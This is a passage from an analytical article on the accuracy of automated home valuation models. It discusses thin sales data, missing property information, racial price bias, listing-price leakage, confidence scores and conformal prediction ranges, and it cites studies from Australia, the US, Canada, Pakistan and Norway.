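Not all of that improvement comes from knowing the home's condition. A spatial regression in the same study reached 0.201 without photos or details of renovations and finishes, apparently by making better use of location. The squared error still fell by 61 percent from that level. Listings also contain clues about the seller. The added features include how urgent the wording sounds and whether the listing has a floor plan, so the model may partly be picking up how the agent marketed the home.

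Listings can also be inaccurate, and *The Architecture of Trust* (2025) cites an estimate that about 30 percent contain materially wrong information, such as overstated floor area. Street-view images may help with homes that have no recent listing. *Leveraging Multimodal LLMs for Built Environment and Housing Attribute Assessment* (2026) describes models trained to rate a building's condition in line with the average opinion of several people, but street-view images don't show the condition of the interior.

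Jojic and Jojic (2025), in *GenZ*, found that photos alone are not enough to value homes accurately. They had GPT-5 describe four photos of each of 535 homes, then looked for yes-or-no questions about the descriptions that would help predict price. When GPT-5 alone proposed about fifty questions, the median error was 38 percent. The researchers' method repeatedly found groups of homes that the pricing model over- or undervalued, asked GPT-5 what set them apart, and turned the answer into a new question. This reduced the median error to about 12 percent. The test set had only about a hundred homes, and the study did not isolate the value of the photos, since both versions used them. But the results suggest that a model needs sales data to learn which details matter in a given market. If so, photos will help least where sales are scarcest.

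Simpler data can help too. Smith and colleagues trained two models for each of 2,059 US counties, one with three property features and one with up to a dozen more. They measured accuracy and fairness, which here means valuing cheap and expensive homes at a similar share of their prices. Both measures changed significantly in 908 counties, and in 907 of those the extra features improved both. The remaining counties may also have improved, but the study included counties with as few as 100 sales, and an improvement is hard to detect with so few. In a separate experiment, adding neighbourhood census data helped most in the cheapest and most expensive fifths of the market.

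Valuation errors for rural homes are harder to explain by missing information. Bogin and Shui (2018), in *Appraisal Accuracy and Automated Valuation Models in Rural Areas*, tested several models on 420,370 US rural home purchases, using data that appraisers had recorded. The best model, a random forest, still had an error in log price of 0.297 on held-out sales, or very roughly 30 percent. The data include the appraiser's rating of each home's condition and construction quality, and these ratings were probably among the models' 115 variables. If so, adding a condition rating does not solve the problem, although a five-point scale describes a house only crudely.

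The clearest evidence against the view would be a study in which detailed condition data reduced errors for ordinary homes but not for rare ones. None of these studies makes that comparison, but Hossain and colleagues have published their dataset, so someone could make it without collecting new data.

### Accurate estimates of unfair prices

Suppose a house would sell for $300,000 in a mostly white neighbourhood, but discrimination lowers its price by 23 percent, to $231,000. Measured against that lower price, an AVM that values the house at $231,000 has no error, while one that values it at $300,000 is 30 percent too high. The model that reproduces the discrimination therefore scores better on every accuracy measure, and a lender that relies on it will lend the owner less.

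Brookings' *Biased appraisals and the devaluation of housing in Black neighborhoods* reports that median home values in majority-Black neighbourhoods were 55 percent lower than in white ones, and 23 percent lower after adjusting for differences in the homes, schools, transport and other amenities. The researchers say they cannot identify the mechanism precisely but consider racial discrimination the best available explanation.

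Edward Pinto and Tobias Peter of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, reproduced the result but argue that the gap instead reflects residents' buying power and social class. When they added a neighbourhood credit-risk score and the share of mortgages with a single borrower, the gap shrank to 8 percent. Brookings replies that the credit score's formula is secret and that having a single borrower is partly a stand-in for race, since 70 percent of approved Black applicants apply alone, compared with 50 percent of white applicants. With the measures of class and buying power that Brookings prefers, most estimates of the gap fall between 15 and 29 percent.

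The dispute is itself about missing information, because any unrecorded difference between neighbourhoods could be mistaken for discrimination or hide it. Finding no price gap between homes in equal condition, with equal surroundings, would be evidence against the biased-prices view, but an AVM's error rate would not be evidence either way.

The harm also depends on how the estimate is used. An estimate that matches a depressed price limits what the owner can borrow but lowers their property tax bill. Smith and colleagues describe a double penalty for owners in majority-Black neighbourhoods, who receive less when they sell and pay tax at a higher effective rate while they own. They argue that moving assessments closer to sale prices would make the tax fairer even if the prices are unjust.

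If discrimination lowers sale prices in a Black neighbourhood, a model with few sales from that neighbourhood may rely on sales elsewhere and so overestimate what its homes would sell for. More local sales data would correct the error, but the estimates would then reflect the discrimination.

### Would an appraiser do better?

A lender that rejects an AVM's estimate usually turns to an appraiser, who also needs comparable sales. Defenders of AVMs conclude that a large error is a reason to avoid the model only if the appraiser would have come closer.

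Bogin and Shui explain why thin markets are hard for human appraisers. An appraiser typically relies on three to five comparable sales, and must use judgement to choose, adjust and weight them. Appraisers also face pressure to avoid a low valuation. Under mortgage rules, the home's value is the lower of the appraisal and the contract price, so a low appraisal may force the buyer to find a larger down payment. According to one study they cite, about 32 percent of sales with a low appraisal fall through. Over 25 percent of rural appraisals were more than 5 percent above the contract price, compared with 12.7 percent in urban areas.

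Appraisers can discriminate too. Engler and Brown (2023), in *AI in Property Valuation*, find the evidence convincing that AVMs are generally less discriminatory than appraisers, although they also warn about biased prices. These positions are compatible because an AVM can reproduce an unfair market price while an appraiser values the home below it. Freddie Mac's data suggest that appraisers do this more often in Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods.

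But these figures do not measure how accurate appraisers are. Appraisers know the contract price, so how close their valuations come to it is weak evidence of what they would have estimated without it. A fair test would have appraisers value homes without knowing the contract price, then compare their estimates and the models' estimates with the sale prices. If the appraisers were much more accurate than the models on rare homes, the human-benchmark argument would fail where lenders need it most. They might well be, since an appraiser can see a ruined interior and knows that a 300-square-metre house isn't worth the same as a 149-square-metre one.

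Such a test could also help separate extrapolation from missing information as causes of the model's errors. Half the appraisers could visit the homes while the others worked only from the model's records. If only those who visited did well, missing information would be the likelier cause. If both groups did badly, the shortage of comparable sales or the noise in prices would be a better explanation. If both did well, the likelier cause would be the model's formula.

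The argument applies less widely than its defenders sometimes suggest. Nobody would send an appraiser to every home on a listing site, so the alternative to a bad estimate there may be no estimate. An AVM can also repeat the same mistake on every similar home in the country, while appraisers' mistakes vary from person to person.

### What each view predicts in sparse regions

Extrapolation and missing information differ most clearly in what they imply about a model's stated confidence. Missing information scatters the model's estimates, and this scatter shows up in past errors, so a vendor can measure it and set price ranges accordingly. But if no home of a certain kind has ever sold, the vendor has no past errors to show how badly the model extrapolates to such homes. Biased prices and the human benchmark are compatible with either explanation, because they concern what the errors mean and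 how much they matter.

| View | Error | Stated confidence | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | Large, in a direction that depends on the type of model | Too high, unless ranges widen enough with distance from the data | Sales of similar homes help a lot; other sales and photos help little |
| Missing information and noisy prices | Large where condition varies or prices are noisy, even with many sales | About right wherever past errors reveal the scatter | Condition data, text and photos help; more sales help little |
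| Biased prices | Possibly small, because estimates match the unfair prices | Possibly well calibrated to the unfair prices | More sales make estimates match the unfair prices more closely |
| Human benchmark | Large for appraisers too | No prediction about the model's ranges | More comparable sales help both models and appraisers |

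## Does error rise where sales are thin?

Errors are usually larger in market segments with few sales. But those segments also tend to have the most varied housing, so a table of errors by price or region rarely shows why the errors are larger. The most informative tests compare a model's estimates for the same homes with and without data on nearby sales.

### A million Australian loan records

The largest recent comparison is Cotality's *Valuation Accuracy Benchmarking Report*, the Australian study that Martin covered in November 2026. It uses about 1.17 million lending records from a rolling two-year period. Cotality compared values from its own AVM, and from two products that involve a valuer's judgement, with full-inspection valuations of the same properties, after adjusting for market movements between the valuation dates. As a benchmark, it also compared full-inspection valuations of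 the same property by two valuation firms.

| Method | Within 10% of a full inspection, all properties | Same, A$1.5–2 million |
|---|---|---|
| AVM | 77% | 64% |
| Desktop valuation (a valuer, but no visit) | 76% | 70% |
| SMARTval (data checks plus a valuer's judgement) | 80% | 74% |
| Another full inspection | 78% | 73% |

Overall, the AVM did about as well as a second valuer. But in the A$1.5–2 million bracket, its performance fell by 13 percentage points, compared with 5 or 6 for the three methods that involve a valuer.

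The inspections used as the benchmark have errors too, and a rough calculation can separate these from the AVM's. Suppose that errors follow a bell curve and that the AVM and the valuers err independently. If two inspections agree within 10 percent 78 percent of the time, each has a typical error of about 5.8 percent, and the AVM's comes to 6.0 percent. In the A$1.5–2 million bracket, the figures are 6.4 percent for an inspection and 8.8 percent for the AVM. So expensive homes are slightly harder for valuers and much harder for the model. The argument that a human would do no better holds in the middle of this market but not near the top. (Independence is a generous assumption, since two valuers who use the same comparable sales can agree on the wrong price.)

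Cotality was testing its own products. The comparison leaves out homes for which the AVM returned no value, and it includes no AVM results for homes above A$2 million. Properties between A$500,000 and A$1 million, where the AVM did best, make up 57 percent of the records.

The AVM's lower accuracy in the upper bracket may be due more to the variety of the homes than to a lack of sales. Houses at A$1.8 million are not rare in Sydney, and CoreLogic's *Valuation Strategy Best Practices*, a guide that Cotality published under its former name, lists lower accuracy in "non-homogenous locations" and higher value bands among the drawbacks of AVMs.

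### Accuracy by price band and by suburb

Microburbs, a smaller Australian vendor, has published sales counts next to its accuracy figures. Its *How Accurate Are Automated Property Valuations Under $800K?* tests its own AVM on homes sold between 2020 and 2025. The third column below divides the number of homes in each price band by the band's width.

| Price band | Homes tested | Homes per A$100,000 of price | Within 10% of sale price |
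|---|---|---|---|
| Under A$300,000 | 4,763 | 1,600 | 78% |
| A$300,000–500,000 | 39,771 | 19,900 | 83% |
| A$500,000–650,000 | 61,968 | 41,300 | 88% |
| A$650,000–800,000 | 76,015 | 50,700 | 90% |
| A$800,000–1.5 million | 152,529 | 21,800 | 86% |
| Above A$1.5 million | 43,928 | – | 81% |

Among the five price bands with an upper limit, the more sales a band has per A$100,000 of price, the more accurate its valuations are, which fits the thin-data explanation. The raw counts seem to contradict that explanation because the band with by far the most sales is only the third most accurate, but that band also covers a very wide price range.

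This fits the thin-data explanation, but it doesn't rule out others. Microburbs describes the homes under A$300,000 as mostly rural and remote, with fewer sales and less uniform housing, so sparse data and varied housing could both contribute to the error. Sorting by sale price also produces some of the pattern, because unusually cheap sales collect in the lowest band and unusually expensive ones in the highest. Sorting by the estimate or by floor area would avoid this.

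The suburb results come closer to separating the two causes. Microburbs tested 1,006 homes in Baldivis, Western Australia, with a median price of A$721,000, and 96 percent of its estimates came within 10 percent. In Frankston, Victoria, where it tested 865 homes with a median of A$730,000, 88 percent did. Misses of more than 10 percent were three times as common in Frankston, although the number of sales and the typical price were similar. The company attributes the good result in Baldivis partly to houses from similar eras on similar lots. This is only one pair of suburbs, and Microburbs chose which suburbs to publish.

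Published error rates may also understate how large errors are where sales are fewest. According to Zillow's *What is a Zestimate?*, the company may show no estimate where recent sales are few or the model's uncertainty is too great, so its error rates leave out some of the homes that are hardest to value.

### Leaving out whole districts

Ahmed and Hawkins tested this more directly by removing the local sales and valuing the same homes. They used about 19,400 records from 2019 for Islamabad and neighbouring Rawalpindi, and 32,000 sales from 2016 for Toronto. Besides floor area, the models' features were mostly distances to city centres, airports, stations and main roads.

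The researchers divided each city's homes into five groups in two ways, first at random and then with a clustering program that used the homes' coordinates, so that each group filled its own part of the city. Each time, they tested the models on homes from a group they had left out of training. Both kinds of test cover the same homes, so differences in housing can't explain the gap between their results.

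The table gives the range across the five groups. The share explained is the fraction of the variation in log price that the model accounts for, and the error is the root-mean-square error in log price.

| City and model | Random homes: explained | Random homes: error | Whole districts: explained | Whole districts: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islamabad–Rawalpindi, boosted trees | 92 to 93% | 0.24–0.25 | 11 to 68% | 0.44–0.86 |
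| Islamabad–Rawalpindi, random forest | 93% | 0.24–0.25 | −3 to 74% | 0.44–0.93 |
| Toronto, boosted trees | 93 to 94% | 0.14–0.15 | 67 to 76% | 0.27–0.32 |
| Toronto, random forest | 93 to 94% | 0.14–0.16 | 42 to 83% | 0.23–0.37 |

The negative value means the forest predicted slightly worse than assigning every home in the district the district's average log price. An error of 0.15 corresponds to an estimate about 16 percent too high or 14 percent too low. At 0.86, the estimate is 2.4 times the price or 42 percent of it. For the boosted model, losing the local sales roughly doubled the error in Toronto and multiplied it by 1.8 to 3.4 in Pakistan. Rambelli and Sigrist found a similar increase in Ohio, from about 0.32 to 0.60.

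The share of price variation a model explains can mislead, because it also depends on how much prices vary within the test district. The Toronto district where the boosted model explained the most, 76 percent, was also one of the two with the largest error. The paper's percentage errors can mislead even more. For random homes in Islamabad–Rawalpindi, they are around 1 percent of the logarithm of the price, but the average error in the price itself was about 17 percent.

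### Why the two tests disagree so much

Neighbouring homes sell for similar prices, partly for reasons that no database records. Ahmed and Hawkins mention one such reason, the premium for living in a gated community. With a random split, about four out of five of a home's neighbours stay in the training data, and the distances to a dozen landmarks identify the home's location almost as well as its coordinates would. The trees can therefore learn that houses in one small area sell for 30 percent more than their features suggest, even without data on the gate. When the whole district is missing from the training data, the model cannot learn the premium.

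If the local premium is independent of the model's other errors, then

error without local sales² = error with local sales² + local premium²

where the last term is the typical size of the premiums that the model can learn only from local sales. In Toronto, an error of 0.145 with local sales and about 0.29 without them implies a local premium of about 0.25. That is larger than all the remaining error. In the Pakistani districts, the same calculation gives between 0.36 and 0.82.

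Random splits also affect which model settings the researchers choose. They tested candidate settings on part of the training data, divided either at random or by area. For the Toronto forests, the random groups mostly led to settings that let trees split groups as small as two homes, while the separate areas led to minimums between 6 and 40 homes. Splitting very small groups helps a model memorise the prices on one street, which improves its score on a random test.

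The random result is still meaningful, because an AVM in daily use usually has sales from the same neighbourhood and can legitimately use them. A lender in central Toronto will never face a market where a fifth of the city has no recorded prices, so the whole-district error is too pessimistic for that lender.

A district can differ from the rest of the city in more than location. In the worst Pakistani case, prices in the test district had a clearly different distribution from those in the training data, and tree models can't predict prices beyond the range of that data. Ahmed and Hawkins acknowledge that their method can force a model to extrapolate, and call this kind of testing a stress test. It suits the three French departments without prices, but is harder than most lending requires.

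Most homes in thin markets have a few sales nearby, rather than hundreds or none. One way to test this case is to hold out a single home and every sale within a set distance of it. The researchers considered a similar method but decided against it, partly because it tests one location at a time and can give unstable results. Still, repeating the test at 200 metres, one kilometre and five kilometres would show how quickly the error grows with distance. A lender could then estimate the error for a home whose nearest comparable sale is three kilometres away.

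Microburbs also held out whole areas, and reports that this lowered its share of estimates within 10 percent of the sale price by only about 3 points. The company doesn't give the size of the areas. If they were small, many test homes would still have had sales just across the boundary.

### American rural homes

The 2018 rural study by Bogin and Shui of the US Federal Housing Finance Agency uses appraisal records from 2012 to 2016. Its absolute error rates are out of date, but few other studies run the same models on both rural and urban homes. Bogin and Shui drew the test homes at random, so most were near homes in the training data.

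| Model | Error in log price, rural | Error in log price, urban |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.297 | 0.189 |
| Linear regression | 0.319 | 0.346 |

The forest was less accurate in rural areas than in urban ones, while the regression was slightly more accurate there. Noisier rural prices alone don't explain this, because they should have made both models worse. Urban prices may depend on location in complicated ways that a forest can learn from dense sales and a simple formula can't. If so, much of the forest's extra error in rural areas comes from having too few sales to learn local detail. The study's boosted trees behaved like the regression, but this is weak evidence against that explanation because they fit even their own training sales no better than the regression did.

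Missing information had an effect of similar size. Bogin and Shui also trained the models using only the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and storeys, the age of the house, the US state and the year of its most recent sale. The forest's rural error rose from 0.297 to 0.404, and its advantage over the regression almost disappeared. The smaller set omits floor area and detailed location as well as condition, so the increase can't be attributed solely to missing what an inspector would notice. But it suggests that a national AVM with only basic public records would do far worse on these homes than the study's best result.

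In a further experiment, Bogin and Shui added urban homes to the training data, one for every two rural homes. On the same rural test homes, the forest's error fell from 0.297 to 0.179, while the regression's rose slightly. If extrapolation were the main problem, sales of a different kind of home shouldn't help this much. They attribute the gain to less overfitting, meaning the forest fitted fewer accidental details of its training sales.

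That explanation may be right, but the gain is surprisingly large. The forest's squared error fell by 64 percent after the training data grew by half, and adding more urban homes after that brought no further improvement. An accidental overlap between the training and test records would have a similar effect. Nothing in the paper suggests this happened, but the result needs repeating before anyone uses it to argue that urban sales can make up for missing rural ones.

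The forest was also less accurate at both ends of the rural market. Its error was 0.375 for the cheapest quarter of homes and 0.322 for the most expensive quarter, which implies about 0.23 for the middle half. Some of that difference again comes from sorting the homes by sale price.

### When the asking price is an input

An AVM can look accurate on rare homes if it has the asking price. This is a form of leakage, because the test gives the model information that nearly reveals the sale price and that it wouldn't have in other uses. The asking price usually comes from someone who has walked through the house, and it influences the sale price because the negotiation starts from it.

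Suppose the owner of home E, which sold for $150,000, had listed it for $155,000. An AVM that stays close to the listing price might then have lowered its estimate from $240,000 to about $155,000. Its recorded error would have fallen from 60 percent to 3 percent, even though the model was no better at valuing homes like E without a listing price.

The published error rates are consistent with a large effect. Zillow's median error is nearly four times as high for homes off the market as for homes on it. The estimate page of Redfin, a rival listing site and brokerage, gives a median error of 1.96 percent for homes on the market and no figure for other homes. Clever's *How Accurate Is a Redfin Home Value Estimate?* puts Redfin's errors at 1.98 percent on the market and 7.72 percent off it, almost the same ratio as Zillow's.

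Off-market figures are also hard to compare over time. In 2019, Redfin announced that its off-market error had fallen from 6.3 to 5.6 percent. It was also extending the estimate to 11 million more properties, including land and multi-family buildings. The later 7.72 percent may partly reflect properties that are harder to value, so it doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse.

The best direct evidence of leakage is a small test in Zillow's *Home Value Estimates* (2017). Zillow's staff took newly listed homes in King County, Washington, and recovered Redfin's earlier estimates from a search engine's stored copies of Redfin's pages. They then compared the estimates from before listing (359 homes) and after listing (404 homes) with the final sale prices.

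| Source of estimate | Median error before listing | Median error after listing |
|---|---|---|
| Zillow | 7.8% | 4.1% |
| Redfin | 9.1% | 2.7% |
| The listing price itself | – | 3.6% |

Redfin's error fell by more than two thirds within days. Zillow, a competitor, criticised Redfin by citing a home in Irmo, South Carolina, that an agent accidentally listed for $129,900,000 instead of $129,900. Redfin's estimate went above $130 million, while Zillow's stayed at around $120,000. The home sold for $130,000.

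Leakage explains only part of the improvement after listing. A new listing often corrects the floor area or the number of bathrooms, and a model should use that information. Redfin's estimates were also more accurate than the listing prices, so the model must have added information beyond the listing price.

But the listing price leaked into Zillow's own estimates too. The company described a home for which its component models gave $40,000, $50,000 and $100,000. It would normally publish an estimate near $50,000, but if the home was listed at $95,000, it would publish $100,000 instead. Zillow considered this figure independent of the seller's opinion because one of its models had produced it without the listing price, but Zillow used the listing price to choose which figure to publish. Zillow now says that it uses the listing price in its estimates for homes on the market, but that the estimates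 don't simply mirror it.

Leakage may also affect the Microburbs results. The company writes that only comparable sales improved its accuracy "beyond entry price", a term it doesn't define. If this is the price the owner originally paid, there is no problem. If it is an asking price, that would explain why listing descriptions added nothing measurable, when they helped so much in Hossain and colleagues' Australian data, and why losing all the sales in an area reduced accuracy so little. The table by price band would then mostly measure how well sellers and agents price homes.

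A lender refinancing a loan and a tax assessor valuing a home that isn't for sale have no asking price to use. A fair test for them uses estimates that the vendor saved before the home was listed, which is easy to do if the vendor keeps dated copies.

### Thin data or varied housing?

The district tests show that removing all local sales causes large errors even though the homes stay the same. The Frankston result suggests that large errors can also be fairly common where sales are plentiful. So both explanations are probably partly right, and they overlap because the number of useful sales depends on how varied the homes are.

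Suppose two suburbs each have 1,000 recent sales, but one has a single type of house and the other has 100 equally common types, with only ten sales of each. If those types differ in recorded features, such as age or lot size, the second suburb has thin data despite its 1,000 sales, and more sales would help, but they would hardly help if the types differ only in unrecorded features, such as the state of the interior. "Varied housing" could describe either case, and the accuracy figures for Frankston don't show which one applies.

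An experiment could separate them with fairly little effort. A model vendor could take a well-documented suburb like Baldivis, delete sales from the training data at random until 500, 100, 20, 5 and then none remained, and value the same test homes each time, then repeat the process in Frankston. In Baldivis the error should stay almost flat until very few sales are left, because averaging a handful of comparable homes works nearly as well as averaging a hundred. In Frankston, deleting sales would soon remove the closest matches. The error there should climb early if the main problem is recorded differences between homes, or start high and change little if it is unrecorded ones.

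The studies above either compare places that differ in many ways at once or remove the local sales completely, so it remains unclear how much accuracy a model loses when a neighbourhood goes from 50 sales to 5. The safest conclusion so far is that valuations can be unreliable when there are no comparable sales, and also when there are many sales but the area is varied.

### Homes that never sell

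All of the American tests, and the Microburbs test, measure error only on homes that sold. If 4 percent of homes sell in a year (an invented figure), then

average error over all homes = 0.04 × error on sold homes + 0.96 × error on unsold homes

Suppose the average error on sold homes is 7 percent. If the unsold homes are equally easy to value, the average across all homes is also 7 percent. If the error on the unsold homes is 12 percent, the overall average is 11.8 percent. The vendor's accuracy table would look the same in both cases.

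There are two reasons to expect the higher figure. Some types of home rarely sell, so there are few sales to compare them with, and a home that last sold decades ago may have changed a lot since anyone updated its record. But some sold homes are unusually hard to value, such as those an investor has just renovated.

Error is also harder to measure in thin segments, even for homes that have sold. If an AVM's true rate of landing within 10 percent of the sale price is 80 percent, and a village has ten test sales, the observed rate has a standard error of about 13 points, so a result of 60 or 100 percent would not be unusual. A vendor could pool many villages to get a steadier figure, but the average might hide the few where the model fails badly.

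The Cotality study partly avoids the selection problem, since a valuer can inspect a home that isn't for sale. Its lending records presumably include many refinanced homes. But the benchmark is a valuer's opinion, so if the valuer and the model both rely on the same unsuitable comparable sale, their shared error doesn't show up.

Another option is to wait for the home to sell, then use a local price index to adjust the sale price back to the date of the estimate. This works reasonably well over a few months. Over ten years, the owner may have added a floor or let the roof rot, and the index may not match how prices changed on that street.

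Australia may soon have many valuations of this kind. Under tax changes announced in the May 2026 Budget, an investment property's value on 1 July 2027 becomes the starting point for calculating future capital gains. Martin reports that about 2.4 million properties may need a valuation for that date, although owners can use a tax-office formula instead. Few of these properties will sell that week. If an owner sells in 2035, the price will show the property's value that year, and any error in the 2027 value will look like a larger or smaller gain.

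## Do confidence scores and price ranges warn of bad estimates?

An Australian owner who gets an automated valuation for July 2027 may not find out for years whether it was right. Until the home sells, the only warning of a bad estimate is the confidence score, forecast standard deviation (FSD) or price range given with it. If these warnings worked, large errors would do much less harm, because a lender could have an appraiser value the doubtful homes and accept the other estimates.

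### How vendors arrive at a score

Vendors can derive an FSD from past errors. They compare old estimates with later sale prices, group the homes, for instance by area or property type, and calculate the spread of percentage errors in each group. Every new home then gets the spread of its group. Vendors can also train a second model to predict the size of the AVM's error. AI Singapore's *Avoiding Costly Mistakes with Uncertainty Quantification for Algorithmic Home Valuations* (2025) describes such a model, which ignores whether an estimate was too high or too low and learns which types of home the AVM values badly.

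Both methods have trouble with a home unlike any that has sold. If the second model is tree-based, it predicts the same error for a 300-square-metre house as for a 149-square-metre one, just as a tree-based AVM gives both the same price.

Many vendors turn the FSD into a score by subtracting it from 100. In Clear Capital's *Definition of FSD (forecast standard deviation)*, an FSD of 7 percent becomes a score of 93. HouseCanary describes the same conversion on a help page about its confidence scores and defines its FSD by the range that captures about 68 percent of sale prices.

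Other vendors' scores measure something else. MLS Now's *Realist Automated Value Model (AVM)* describes a score from 60 to 100 that rates how reliable and useful the data on the home and its comparables are. The product provides a separate FSD. A score of 80 is the middle of that scale, but at Clear Capital it would mean an FSD of 20 percent. Chrisman Commentary (2026), a mortgage trade newsletter, describes lenders who get a "92" from one provider, a "B" from another and "High" from a third.

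Even two vendors who both subtract an FSD from 100 can report different scores for the same errors, because they may define the FSD differently. Suppose that 95 percent of the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percent, and the other 5 percent follow one with a standard deviation of 40 percent. The standard deviation of all the errors together is 10.2 percent, so a vendor who uses that as the FSD would report a score of 90. But 68 percent of the prices fall within 5.3 percent of the estimate, so a vendor who defines the FSD by that range would report a score of 95. The two definitions agree only if all the errors follow a single bell curve, and a few very large errors are enough to make the scores differ.

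According to a Freddie Mac white paper, the "standard deviation" some vendors report may describe how well the model's coefficients fitted when the vendor created the model. A flexible model can fit its training sales far more closely than it predicts new ones, so such a figure would make nearly every estimate look too reliable.

MISMO's common confidence score should make scores from different vendors easier to compare, and the standard covers how to test scores as well as how to calculate them. But it doesn't add sales data for kinds of home that have none, so two vendors could follow it perfectly and both assign too much confidence to their estimates for a property such as a castle.

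### Checking the scores against sale prices

A lender can test a vendor's scores without knowing how the vendor calculates them. The lender collects estimates made before the sale prices were known, groups them by stated FSD, and compares the spread of each group's actual errors with that FSD. The table shows invented results for 3,000 homes.

| Stated FSD | Homes | Sold within one FSD of the estimate | FSD that would have been right |
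|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,500 | 70% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 66% | 10.5% |
| 20% | 500 | 45% | 33% |

Overall, 64.5 percent of the homes sold within one FSD of the estimate, fairly close to the expected 68 percent. The grouping shows that the vendor's figures are about right for most homes but much too optimistic for those with the highest FSDs.

These scores still rank the homes correctly by likely error, so they would work well for deciding which homes need an appraiser. But a lender that used them to set a safety margin would lose money on the last group, because it would allow for a typical error of 20 percent when the actual typical error was 33 percent.

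Grouping homes by score can also miss failures. The 1,500 homes with an FSD of 5 percent might include 30 remote cottages whose estimates are usually off by 40 percent, and they would barely affect the group's result. To find them, the lender would have to group by location or property type as well, but the groups soon become too small to give a reliable figure.

### Building a range from past errors

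Split conformal prediction is the standard way to build a range without assuming a bell curve. To get ranges with 90 percent coverage, a modeller would do the following:

1. Randomly divide the past sales into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Train the AVM on the training set only.
3. Use it to value the *n* homes in the calibration set, and record each absolute error, *sᵢ* = |priceᵢ − estimateᵢ|.
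4. Sort these errors from smallest to largest and pick the one in position *k* = (*n* + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. Call it *q*.
5. Give each new home the range from estimate − *q* to estimate + *q*.

For any other target, written 1 − α, the position *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With *n* = 99 calibration sales and a 90 percent target, *k* is 90. If the 90th smallest error is €45,000, a home with an estimate of €300,000 gets a range of €255,000 to €345,000.

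The guarantee is that

P(price lies in the range) ≥ 1 − α

and it rests on one main condition, called exchangeability. The calibration sales and the new sale must be like cards from a shuffled deck, so that every order is equally likely. The new home's error then has the same chance of ranking 1st, 2nd or 100th among the hundred errors, and the chance that it ranks in the first 90 is 90 percent.

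This argument holds even if the AVM is inaccurate. A model that valued every home in France at €250,000 would also get valid ranges, though they would be very wide.

Exchangeability fails if the market moves between the calibration sales and the new one, or if the mix of new homes differs from the mix in the calibration sales. Weighting the calibration errors can partly correct for a known difference in mix. Even when exchangeability holds, the ranges can fail for rare homes. If one home in a thousand is a castle, among both past and new sales, the guarantee still holds even if the range misses the price of every castle.

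### What an average of 90 percent can hide

The guarantee covers all homes together. Suppose the ranges contain the price for 92.1 percent of ordinary homes, which make up 95 percent of the market, and for only 50 percent of the rest. Then

0.95 × 92.1% + 0.05 × 50% = 90.0%

and a test on the whole market would find nothing wrong. The rare homes could even have zero coverage if the ordinary ones had 94.7 percent.

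Lenders would prefer a guarantee that the range will contain the price 90 percent of the time for each exact kind of home. Hjort and colleagues cite a proof by Lei and Wasserman that, without further assumptions about prices, only infinitely wide ranges can give this guarantee. For example, the town's sales of smaller homes are consistent with a price of €550,000, €700,000 or any other amount for the 300-square-metre house. A method that guarantees 90 percent coverage for such a house in every possible market has to allow for all of these prices, so its range can't have limits.

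A modeller can get around this result in two ways. One is to assume something about the market, for instance that price per square metre changes only gradually with size. The other is to settle for 90 percent coverage within broad groups and calibrate each group on its own sales, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction.

Calibrating by group can also make ranges more useful by narrowing them. In *Reliable Prediction Intervals for Automated Rental Valuations*, Van Besien (2026) used Flemish rental data that included little more than each home's location, type, energy performance and number of bedrooms. Calibrating separately by number of bedrooms made the 95 percent ranges up to 5.3 percent narrower than the standard method.

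But each group needs at least nine calibration sales for a 90 percent range, or nineteen for a 95 percent range. With eight sales, the position *k* for a 90 percent range is 9, and there is no ninth error to pick. Broader groups contain more sales, but they may mix castles with so many ordinary houses that the range doesn't reflect the errors on castles. Giving castles their own group avoids this but may leave too few sales to calibrate the range.

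### Sixteen kinds of range in Oslo

The Oslo study compared several ways of making ranges reliable in each part of the city. Hjort and colleagues randomly divided their 26,362 apartment sales, all from 2016 and 2017, into equal sets for training, calibration and testing. Their boosted tree model's estimates were within 10 percent of the price for 71 percent of the test apartments and within 20 percent for 94 percent. They then built 90 percent ranges using four ways of scoring the errors.

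| Error score | What it measures | Resulting range |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The error in kroner | Equally wide in kroner for every apartment |
| Price-normalised | The error divided by the estimate | The same percentage of every estimate |
| Difficulty-normalised | The error divided by the error that a simple second model predicts | Wider where the second model expects larger errors |
| Quantile-based | How far the price lies outside a range learned from the apartment's features | The learned range, with both ends moved by a fixed amount |

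Lim and Bellotti developed the price-normalised score in *Normalized nonconformity measures for automated valuation models* (2021), using sales from Ames, Iowa. The score adjusts for price because errors in money terms tend to grow with price.

For a 90 percent range, the quantile-based method needs one model trained to predict the price that 5 percent of similar homes fall below, and another trained to predict the price that 95 percent fall below. The training penalises overestimates and underestimates unequally. For the upper limit, a prediction €1 too low is penalised 19 times as heavily as one €1 too high, which pushes the prediction up until only about one price in twenty exceeds it. The modeller then uses the calibration sales to work out how far to move the two limits outwards, or inwards if the learned ranges were too wide.

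The researchers combined each score with four ways of calibrating: using all the calibration sales equally, only those in the same city district, only those within one kilometre, or all of them with more weight on nearby sales. In the weighted version, a sale 800 metres away counted half as much as one next door, and a sale 1.6 kilometres away counted one sixteenth as much.

All sixteen combinations had close to 90 percent coverage citywide. The price-normalised ranges were the narrowest, with a median width of about 32 percent of the price. The standard score with citywide calibration generally did worst, with wide ranges and the most uneven coverage across districts. Local calibration improved it considerably.

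With citywide calibration, the quantile-based ranges already performed much more evenly across districts than the standard ones, and local calibration changed little. This is probably because their learned limits depend on location, size and age, so a district with unpredictable prices gets wider ranges even before calibration. The standard method uses one number, *q*, for every apartment in the city.

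In a simulation with artificial prices in place of the real ones, the standard score was among the best when the scatter was the same everywhere. The more complicated methods are therefore worth using only where some areas are harder to value than others.

Oslo is a poor test of what happens where sales are sparse. The dataset has no detached houses, and over 90 percent of the apartments measure 100 square metres or less. There were nearly 8,800 calibration sales, or about 600 per district. The one-kilometre method could widen its search when it found no sales nearby, but this was rarely necessary.

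The random split also ignored time, so sales from late 2017 could help set the range for an apartment sold in early 2016, which no lender could do in practice. The study's main measure of evenness adds up the sizes of the gaps between actual coverage and 90 percent, ignoring whether coverage is too high or too low. A district with 85 percent coverage therefore counts the same as one with 95 percent, although only the first has overconfident ranges.

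### Norwegian municipalities with few sales

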